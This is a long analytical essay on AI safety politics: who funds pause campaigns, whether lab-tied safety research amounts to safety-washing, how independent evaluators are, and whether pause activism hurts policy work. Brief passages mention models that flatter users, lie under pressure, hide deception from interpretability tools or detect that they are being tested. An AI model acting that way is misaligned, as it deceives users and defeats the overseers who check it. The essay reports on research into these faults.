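Elmore organized effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, before she left to campaign for a pause. She says Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as either a policy or a cause for advocacy. She attributes the refusal to Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic. She has not said what the reasons were, so others cannot judge them.

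Elmore then appealed to the movement's ordinary members. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, holds a yearly election in which users vote on which charities should share a pot of donations. In 2024 Elmore spent a lot of time answering what she called very demanding questions there. PauseAI US ranked well but narrowly missed the winning places. Some donors who had read the discussion gave separately, and she thought the effort had been worthwhile, if only just. She stayed out of the 2025 election, mainly because her father was dying, but also because she no longer thought persuading effective altruists was worth her time.

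She wrote that effective altruists would not come to her protests and that they then cited the protests' small size as a reason to dismiss the whole strategy. This complaint deserves more attention than it got. A movement needs people and money before it can show results, so a funder who waits for results may never see any. But the same is true of every new organization, including those that deserve to fail. A commenter asked PauseAI for its wins and costs in numbers, which any donor would want.

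Elmore denies that she is short of funders. When a commenter mentioned her fundraising difficulties, she took offense, named FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) among her many backers, and said her income was healthier than that of charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. The commenter withdrew the remark and added that a funder's refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to almost saying yes.

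The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could afford to do more. Its *Finances* describes a major unconditional gift in 2021 from the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin, part of which serves as an endowment, and FLI takes no money from Big Tech. SFF gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor. Whatever FLI and SFF gave PauseAI US, the group was still planning on $440,000 a year. If a funder that shares the goal of a pause and has no stake in an AI company doesn't give a very large amount, a funder with ties to Anthropic may have had reasons other than those ties for giving nothing.

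### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The best-documented funding refusals involve the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which was not asking for a pause. CAIP began lobbying Congress in 2023 for compulsory private audits of the most advanced models and a small government office that could block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, found that proposing a pause to congressional staff led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but he wanted the government to be able to impose a pause later.

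CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took 80 hours of work, while raising a year's pay for that person took one hour. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May it had ten staff, costs of $133,000 a month and about $150,000 in the bank, and in June Green-Lowe announced that it had shut down. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to change draft bills, none of which passed.

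Open Philanthropy had turned CAIP down, as had Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; Macroscopic Ventures; the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes smaller grants; and several others. MIRI also refused, and it is very unlikely to have done so to protect Anthropic, since it campaigns for an international halt.

Green-Lowe complained in May that none of the funders had offered a specific criticism, but the rejection from Open Philanthropy that he later published contains one. Open Philanthropy admired CAIP's policy ideas but had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes", and judged its lobbying record better than expected but still not good enough. It also said it set an especially high bar for groups of CAIP's legal type, which may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Green-Lowe asked how many bills CAIP should have changed, or how many meetings it should have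 held, for $2 million. That is a fair question, and the rejection contained nothing to help an applicant answer it.

Several people who knew the funding world blamed CAIP's own failings: it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members early. A former CAIP employee came to think these mistakes had mattered more than they first appeared to, but still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high.

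Other funders had different doubts. One LTFF manager worried that CAIP was conflating the risk of extinction with the everyday unreliability of AI, and that it would sacrifice honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which CAIP had openly stated its fear of extinction. Another manager, who had once worked at CAIP, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. An adviser to SFF, which had supported CAIP earlier, admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". These doubts don't look like a coordinated effort to protect AI companies, and the first LTFF manager was worried that CAIP might be too timid.

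### Green-Lowe's census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe set out a broader explanation in a series of posts that spring. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought this was backwards because research has no political power until somebody takes it to a legislator. As evidence, he listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail or presented to decision-makers. The former CAIP employee found that less than 2 percent of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Allowing for unpublished grants, the employee estimated the true share at between 1 and 15 percent, with a best guess of about $20 million a year out of $800 million.

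Green-Lowe suspected that funders who wanted to prevent a catastrophe neglected advocacy because they preferred people like themselves. To test this, he went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the staff who handle AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had worked full time in politics or government for several years and had at some point tried to persuade others of a political position. He did not count research at a Washington think tank.

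He counted one clear expert, five borderline cases at half an expert each, and ten people with roughly a year of political experience at 15 percent each, for the equivalent of five experts. Fifteen other people had mainly done research. He also counted the five borderline cases and three of the ten as half a researcher each, which brought the total to 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every advocate.

The weights are arbitrary, and some of the choices favor his conclusion. He classed recent graduates as researchers and left out SFF's anonymous advisers, who help decide its grants. The borderline cases include jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. But even if all five borderline cases counted as full advocates and none as researchers, researchers would outnumber advocates by more than two to one.

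The census is a weaker explanation. A field made up mostly of researchers will produce grantmakers who used to be researchers, whether or not they are biased, and Green-Lowe did not compare the decisions of grantmakers with and without political experience. He was also a rejected applicant, though he sent the funders drafts and corrected the errors they found. One grant manager told him that public complaints like his would make it harder to hire the political experts he wanted.

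Commenters offered other explanations. One thought that most big funders had investments in AI companies, or friends who did, and would avoid anything that might slow AI down. The same commenter noted an exception: Tallinn had invested in Anthropic and still funded CAIP. A government relations professional suggested that press coverage like Politico's had made federal policy work riskier for well-known donors. If so, the accusation that Open Philanthropy was buying influence in Washington may have contributed to the loss of funding for a group that wanted to regulate AI companies. The commenter did not know whether the coverage had affected any of CAIP's funders.

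### What the funders say

Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy declines the vast majority of what it sees, that people can't infer the reason from a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He said his team often thought a project was good but declined it because the team was the wrong funder or had other priorities that quarter. This is true of most foundations, but a funder that never explains its refusals also avoids criticism of its reasons.

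Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's limits were partly practical. Peter Favaloro, who makes its technical safety grants, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back even technical research, which nobody accuses Open Philanthropy of opposing. He also said that when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

Open Philanthropy had also long doubted that regulation would help. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written before the pause dispute began, asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. A funder that was unsure about ordinary regulation would have been at least as unsure about a national pause. Muehlhauser has since called for substantial rules, and has written that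 the greatest barrier to reducing the risk is a lack of political will. PauseAI says it builds political will, and Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she needed more public support before she could act. Muehlhauser would presumably answer that public argument is only a small part of the work needed, but his view of political will makes it harder for him to justify spending almost nothing on public argument.

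Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants for others to fund, chiefly Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Habryka said Good Ventures had once approved almost every recommendation, but that by 2024 the relationship had changed and it had stopped funding whole areas. He estimated that it still supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team, which advised more than 20 other donors. He also said those donors reject most of his team's suggestions. So a project that Good Ventures will not fund may get no money even if Open Philanthropy's staff like it.

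Good Ventures has been reluctant to fund some right-of-center advocacy, but nobody has shown that it rules out any other kind of AI policy work, including pause campaigns. Habryka thought a group could lose its grant by publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz. If he is right, Elmore's accusations have made later support less likely, whatever the reason for the first refusal.

### Strategy or quality?

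For CAIP, the record partly separates funders' doubts about the strategy from their doubts about the people carrying it out. Funders had both, but these are hard to weigh against each other because no funder published a score. Green-Lowe wanted funders to adopt written criteria with points for each, as he had seen in grants for homeless services. An LTFF manager replied that no functional fund in the world had formalized criteria, which is wrong, since Green-Lowe could point to several. LTFF managers do rate applications from −5 to +5, but they use a single number for both the strategy and the people.

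There is much less evidence about the pause campaigns, because nobody has published Open Philanthropy's reasons for refusing to fund Elmore. Individual donors have been more open about their reasons. One thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because PauseAI does not work in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced models. An advocate whom Elmore had repeatedly attacked in online posts would not fund PauseAI US while she was there, or PauseAI while it shared the name. Another donor read the same posts, liked many of them, and thought PauseAI US was a good prospect, partly because Anthropic's money was unlikely to reach it.

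These are ordinary disagreements about where a campaign works and who runs it, and Open Philanthropy could have shared some of them. It could also have refused for the reason Elmore gives. Its grants to other groups would be better evidence than anyone's recollection. If it turned down PauseAI US but funded a more experienced organization with the same demand, it probably had doubts about quality. If it turned down every such group, its doubts were about the demand.

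## Is safety research tied to AI companies a form of safety-washing?

Open Philanthropy turned down pause campaigners while funding a lot of technical safety research, and many safety researchers now work at AI companies or need their cooperation. Some critics call this research safety-washing because they think it makes AI development look safer than it is. They may mean that it helps companies build more powerful models, that it reassures the public without reducing the risk, or that the people doing it can't speak freely. A project can be open to one of these complaints without the others. For example, a method that makes chatbots follow instructions may prevent some accidents and also increase sales, while a researcher whose work has no commercial use may still have signed away the right to criticize an employer.

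### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far safety research differs from ordinary AI research. They asked whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests) measure anything that doesn't improve anyway as models become more capable. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from inside the field.

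They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, which means that models good at one task were mostly good at the others.

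Finally, for each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability score and by benchmark result, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an example with four invented models. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules.

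| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.40 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.21 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 1.21 | 70 | 75 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 1.40 | 65 | 50 |

Model A's rescaled scores are −1.34 in mathematics and −0.63 in reading. Because there are only two benchmarks and their scores tend to rise together, each gets a weight of about 0.71, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.34 − 0.63), or −1.40. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in swapping C and D, so their correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation is 1 − 60/60, or 0. A company that replaced A with D could advertise a rise in truthfulness from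 30 to 65 when it had only trained a more capable model, even though D is less resistant to jailbreaks than A.

The real benchmarks differed just as much.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Good answers about long texts; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
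| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The negative correlations mean that more capable models flattered users more and had more knowledge about weapons.

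How closely a measure correlated with accuracy sometimes depended on its formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models, while another measure, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a company can improve the score without improving calibration.

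These results show that a company can present greater capability as progress on safety, which is closer to the complaint about false reassurance. They don't show that safety researchers made models more capable. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had done something like this when it reported one half of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that half only for comparison. A high correlation isn't always bad news. If a real safety problem shrinks as models improve, researchers can work on something else, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

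The models in the study date from 2024 and earlier, so the "around half" figure may not hold for today's benchmarks. But some later developments support the argument. GPQA, which had a 77.7% correlation with capability in the study, is a set of science questions written partly for research on supervising AI, and companies came to report it as an ordinary test of scientific reasoning. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, a difference that a test like TruthfulQA would have obscured.

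### Ngo's account of the leading labs

The most detailed accusation that safety researchers sped up AI comes from a participant, Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI at the three leading labs that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

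Much of the story is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw RLHF as a first step toward supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued that this research needed stronger language models, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, partly because they hoped a model that could look things up would be more honest. One member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

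Irving then moved to DeepMind, whose leadership had paid little attention to language models. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis has since said that RLHF was necessary "to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper was about training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was building Claude's predecessor in order to have something to align.

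Ngo accuses people of justifying whatever they wanted to build by imagining a worse world in which they had not built it, and their colleagues of being too polite or too frightened to object. A favorite justification was that if developers held back, easy improvements would accumulate as an "overhang" and then arrive all at once, so it was safer to make them early. Ngo points out that people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit the pace. Ngo does not, however, claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

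The best reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising models whose work is hard for people to check. Marks would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and accepted that if those choices had made things worse, that would be a reason to change course. But Marks thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. Today's models could do far more damage than they do, and they reason in text that people can monitor. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are also alignment faults, so fixing them will nearly always make the products more valuable. Ngo agreed that some things had gone better than expected, but thought this was mostly luck.

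Ngo's evidence on RLHF was also weaker than it first looked. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. Ngo countered with OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, noted that the RLHF model had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters, and Ngo conceded that accounting for this could greatly reduce the figure. Ngo also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's research on how models improve with scale, after a reader pointed to evidence that the company had delayed publishing it for about six months.

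Readers also disagreed about the overhang. One defended the original argument that if AI reaches a dangerous level sooner, it will have fewer chips to run on, so the last and riskiest stretch will take longer. Another replied that spending on chips now seems likely to grow fastest just as AI begins to automate its own development, which would mean the early acceleration came at nearly the worst time. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's record, thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

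The deeper disagreement is about what to compare the researchers' record with. One reader thought they had made alignment worse only if it would be in better shape had they never existed, which the reader considered unlikely. Another compared the record with what they could have done instead, such as refusing capabilities work and staffing many more groups like METR. Ngo makes a strong case in his history that people who cared about safety built much of the technology behind ChatGPT, but the history can't establish how much later others would have built it. One commenter guessed two to four years at most, without showing a calculation, and Ngo doesn't think anyone can estimate such delays reliably.

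One of the *Safetywashing* researchers offered the paper's results in support of Ngo. Pause advocates can use the history too. Ngo is "more excited about them" than about the rest of the field because they have shown more courage, but doubts they understand politics well enough to reliably do good.

### Interpretability's promises

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems less open to the charge of building better chatbots but is more open to that of false reassurance, because a company that can "read" its model sounds as if it has the model under control. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) examined the ways the research was supposed to reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them. Segerie doubted that interpretability would let auditors catch a deceptive model or help predict future systems, since researchers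 mostly used it to explain behavior they had already seen. Segerie also warned that successful interpretability could help companies make models more capable.

Ngo was among the first to object, writing that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is true of some research, but almost any project could use this argument to avoid explaining how it will help. Other defenders pointed out that every technique for building aligned models can also help to build better ones, so the warning about capabilities would count against most alignment research. A pause advocate could accept that conclusion. Segerie later became more hopeful about the field's progress but still agreed with the post's view of what safety researchers should prioritize.

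A more technical argument is that a model could hide deception in its internal calculations as thoroughly as encryption hides a message, so that no inspection would find it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that this is possible in principle but argues that the kinds of systems training produces are unlikely to do it. If so, detection is not hopeless, but researchers still have to show that a particular tool works on a particular model.

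By 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had publicly lowered his ambitions for the field. He said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that interpretability would not realistically provide the robust guarantees some people wanted. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that July, described a smaller hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other methods filling the gaps.

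Later that year, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team would instead choose measurable tasks that stand in for a safety problem and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic researchers who were studying whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. Simply adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

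A team is hard to accuse of overselling its work when its leader says this openly. When a company cites interpretability as evidence of safety, outsiders can also follow the team's approach and ask whether interpretability found anything that a less resource-intensive test would have missed.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that under this standard, which requires researchers to beat simple methods on a chosen task, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Its example is Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which turn a model's internal activity into written explanations. The part that writes the explanation can invent thoughts the model never had, and readers can't trace which internal activity led to which words. A fluent but false explanation would be an especially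 persuasive kind of false reassurance, so companies should report how often the explanations they publish are wrong.

### What company researchers can say

In a reply to Ngo, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described the pressure on its researchers. When this person joined in 2018, staff monitored everything researchers said in public. They coached anyone asked about existential risk to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism, then talk about health or climate. It took months of internal campaigning to relax these practices. The former employee said the resistance came from middle managers who didn't think powerful AI was near, not from senior leadership, and that conditions steadily improved as safety became respectable. This person added that their old training still made it hard to say much more about the company.

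The account describes one company some years ago, but it is more specific than most such accusations. It also directly supports the complaint, since DeepMind was discouraging its experts from telling the public about a risk that some of them took seriously.

In other cases, people held back criticism without being told to. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and admits to having done no better. When another writer questioned the safety community's silence about AI companies, Ngo downvoted the post, probably for fear that it would alienate OpenAI. A rule protecting employees who speak out would not have changed that vote.

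Marks, who works at Anthropic, publishes less than before, partly because some of the work would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and partly because publishing work that makes models more valuable would mean arguing with colleagues. Yet Marks also wrote publicly that speeding up one's favorite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and recommended METR, Redwood Research, government institutes and the companies' own safety teams as better places to work. Anthropic's researchers evidently have some freedom to say unwelcome things, but outsiders can't see what they leave out.

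### Evaluators' access, pay and right to publish

METR needs a company's cooperation to test a model before its release, so the company decides how much time METR has and what it can see beyond the model itself. METR relies mostly on donors and says AI companies do not pay it for evaluations, though they have given it free use of models and computing credits. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company that dislikes METR's findings can still refuse to cooperate next time.

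The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded but relies on companies' agreement to test unreleased models. Palisade Research often tests models that are already on sale, so it needs nobody's permission to publish, but by then the public already has access to them.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, apologized in January 2025 and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch.

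OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back for checking. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Even if OpenAI kept its word, a hard test that its rivals could not see would have helped it judge which research methods were working. An evaluator can therefore contribute to capabilities without building models. The secrecy hurt Epoch's reputation more than the funding did, because if readers had known about the funding, they could have taken it into account when they saw o3's score.

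For METR, better access has sometimes meant less control over what it publishes. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. METR disclosed in its report that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that, unlike its other published reports, this one needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it had examined. OpenAI had an interest in approving that conclusion, so readers can't tell from the report whether METR could have published a less favorable one on the same terms.

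METR's October 2026 report on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring shows that a lab-adjacent group can publish findings the lab would not welcome. But one report can't show how much a company would let evaluators publish if a finding threatened a major release. The terms for publication will matter more if evaluators get the employee-like access Amodei has promised, because people with company laptops will see far more that the company can call confidential. Evaluators could publish those terms before they start work, including who can remove a passage, on what grounds, and how long the company can delay a report.

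## Does pause activism damage the credibility of AI policy work?

Researchers who need a company's cooperation have a reason to avoid campaigners who want to stop that company's work. Many governance advocates with no such ties also avoid these campaigners, because they think pause activism makes lawmakers less willing to listen to anyone who worries about AI. They say that protests look unserious or partisan, that campaigners get facts wrong, that a pause is a bad policy that discredits better ones, and that campaigners insult potential allies. Good evidence supports some of these complaints, but the critics rarely name a legislator who turned a governance group away because of another group's protest.

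### Chants, placards and allies

In 2024 a LessWrong user who agreed with PauseAI's goal, and had found its members thoughtful, wrote a post calling the group harmful to the cause. The user objected mainly to activists in general, who had damaged works of art, blocked roads and lied about their opponents. PauseAI did none of this, but it looked and sounded like groups that did, so the user expected the public to distrust it and then arguments for AI safety too. The post cited no survey and no example of anyone PauseAI had put off. One commenter found it too shallow to change their mind about anything.

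On the EA Forum, another critic said that PauseAI's protesters had called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. Asked for evidence, the critic linked to a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis was reckless, and conceded that they might have misremembered the rest. A defender thought "reckless" was tame for a protest. In the same discussion, someone compared governance staff to professional soccer players, and PauseAI to a beginner who wanders onto the field and makes the team look bad. A pause supporter replied that none of the professionals was trying to score. Another participant called this completely false but could not say more, and the supporter answered that the secrecy was part of the problem. An adviser who persuades a senator in private can't easily prove it, so outsiders do have to take the value of governance work on trust.

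Some people avoid pause activism for reasons that have little to do with its effectiveness. One LessWrong user who supports PauseAI US said that defending it felt silly because research and long policy reports have higher status than protests. Others thought that a pause was politically impossible and that asking for one would get them excluded from policy discussions. Jason Green-Lowe's experience at the Center for AI Policy partly supports this view, since congressional staff quickly ended the meeting when he proposed a pause. But he made the proposal himself, so his experience doesn't show that a governance group suffers when someone else makes it.

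The complaint about partisanship is easier to check. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI, a newer campaign called Pull the Plug and several other groups marched between the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI counted 300 participants and called it the largest AI safety protest so far. The official aim was to get Altman and Amodei to support a pause under an international treaty. But Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that many marchers talked about data centers and water use, and several thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as memes. One man who had come because of extinction risk wrote afterward that most of the speeches were generic left-wing attacks on big technology companies. Another participant said that PauseAI's own representative gave a speech that didn't mention extinction.

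A PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was for journalists, politicians and the general public, not for LessWrong readers, and that sharing it with people who had other worries had done little harm. One effective altruist had already warned in a 2024 discussion, *Why hasn't there been any significant AI protest*, that protests by effective altruists alone would be "pathetically small", and that a large one would need alliances with people such as AI ethicists. PauseAI therefore faces criticism both for small marches of like-minded people and for larger ones that blur its message. It can reduce the blurring by choosing its speakers more carefully, and it need not look left-wing, since the largest annual protest in the United States is the March for Life, against abortion.

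### The Pentagon flyer

The best-documented dispute about accuracy concerns a protest that Holly Elmore organized outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. She had planned a general protest, but then OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy, and TIME reported that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. Elmore added a "small ask", a specific demand tied to this news, to her permanent "big ask" of a pause. Her press release wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out the company's mission, when it had changed only the rules for customers of its public services. When Elmore noticed the error, she spent hours tracking down copies, added a note to those she corrected and told the protesters' group chat.

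Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the correction left the main problem in place. OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people. *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024) points out that the announcement mentioned none of this. Samin said that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came to the protest to oppose military uses of AI that might help Israel, and that his housemate no longer wanted to attend after learning the details. He proposed a good test for publicity, which is whether people want to come more as they learn more of the facts.

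Another commenter concluded that the flyer would significantly mislead an ordinary reader whether it said "charter" or "usage policy", but declined to call it deceptive because deception depends on intent. Elmore accepted much of this. She said she had been too immersed in the subject to realize that people would assume the work involved weapons. Samin quoted messages from late January in which he had warned her about that reading, and he later became more inclined to think that she had known. His warning doesn't prove that she wanted to mislead anyone. She was handling nearly all the publicity herself and found his corrections endless, so she may not have taken it in.

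Samin wanted effective altruists to create a mechanism for catching such errors. Elmore refused to subject PauseAI US to one, because it was not an effective altruist organization, but she planned to have her first employee check all its communications. The commenter said campaigners in particular need to be accurate, because a reader who decides that both sides are spinning the facts will probably do nothing, which helps whichever side is already more powerful.

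There have been other lapses. PauseAI wrote in 2026 that people who joined the London march over current harms had "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at a meeting afterward. Someone who was there said that nobody had converged on anything and that the organizers had agreed on the demand before the march. Oliver Habryka accused ControlAI of using cherry-picked statistics to exaggerate the danger of deepfakes in an earlier campaign whose real purpose, he said, was to slow AI down. Gabriel Alfour replied that the campaign's full report contained its arguments and that Habryka had never sent him a case against them. These disputes don't affect whether advanced AI is dangerous, but small groups that ask the public to believe them over large companies will lose credibility if they make many such mistakes.

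### Leicht's case against a pause

Pause proposals have had critics within AI safety from the start. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argued that a pause could make later progress more sudden, leaving researchers less time to see what a system was doing and correct it. The most detailed recent case against a pause is more political. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht, a former lobbyist and AI policy worker, argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. Leicht was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centers.

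Leicht first argues that AI is developing under unusually lucky conditions. Progress depends on scarce chips and huge data centers, so it is fairly gradual, and governments can keep track of the few companies involved. Those companies have to compete for staff and customers, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause ruined the companies' investors, the next serious attempt might come from a government or an autocracy. The rebuttal *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that a pause is meant to gain time, not to reset these conditions, and that competition also drives companies to race. Leicht concedes that he had not developed this argument well, and adds that people now know advanced AI is possible, so if a pause closes the current route they will look for others, perhaps ones that need fewer chips and are easier to hide.

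Leicht's main argument is that the bill's coalition lacks the political center. Sanders is on the left, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the bill. Leicht calls this a horseshoe because the two ends come close together. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and earlier ideas that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit card interest, did not pass. A pause proposal may even make moderates more cautious. Senators who want to regulate AI can now easily show that they aren't hostile to technology by condemning the moratorium.

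Leicht's critic answered that voters' interest in AI is growing faster than their interest in any other issue, which makes past votes a poor guide. The critic also thought that passing a moderate law counted as success only if the law solved the problem. Later events give the critic some support. In September 2026 the AI company leaders endorsed a slower pace, which would have been hard to imagine in the politics Leicht described, although they did not endorse a pause.

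Leicht thinks that if the coalition won, it would pass the wrong kind of pause. People worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies have bigger lobbies than people worried about extinction, so they would get their way whenever the two groups disagreed over details. A similar alliance had already fought federal preemption of state AI laws, but its members needed to agree only on what to block. Politicians would want to finish a domestic moratorium before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer, so Leicht expects them to pass the moratorium and promise to deal with other countries later.

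Computing power, money and researchers would then move abroad. A single country that refused to join a later treaty could attract them and become the new center of AI development. Partial success is progress with most laws, but Leicht thinks a partial pause would be worse than none because AI development would continue outside the control of democracies.

*Contra Leicht* predicts that the American national security establishment would strongly oppose a unilateral pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht reasonably replied that this requires a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress, and security officials strong enough to delay it during long negotiations but unable or unwilling to kill it. His critic found Leicht's own scenario just as narrow, because in it pause advocates are strong enough to make the idea popular but too weak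 to shape the law. Leicht's scenario is easier to believe, because a small group can help start a campaign and still have little say when larger lobbies negotiate the bill.

The bill partly supports Leicht's argument. It includes restrictions on chip exports, which he feared a coalition might drop, but he points out that these would not stop other countries from pooling the chips they already have or building new supply chains. Leicht also acknowledges that pause advocates usually want an international agreement. PauseAI has said that individual countries should pause right away, but in 2026 it described its demand as a binding treaty, "never a unilateral pause". *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* also argues for a global pause, and ControlAI opposes a domestic ban on data centers. Leicht's argument against all of them depends on his prediction that legislators would pass a domestic pause anyway.

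### Is there a moderate wing?

Campaigners often say that even a failed demand for a pause makes milder rules look reasonable. This is called the radical flank effect, and Leicht accepts that it can happen when moderates want a gentler version of what the radicals want. He can't find such moderates in the Senate. Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the premise of the moratorium within hours, and a recent proposal from Elissa Slotkin seemed to address different problems. He expects any moderates who do borrow from the campaign to talk about jobs, which worry more voters, and leave out extinction.

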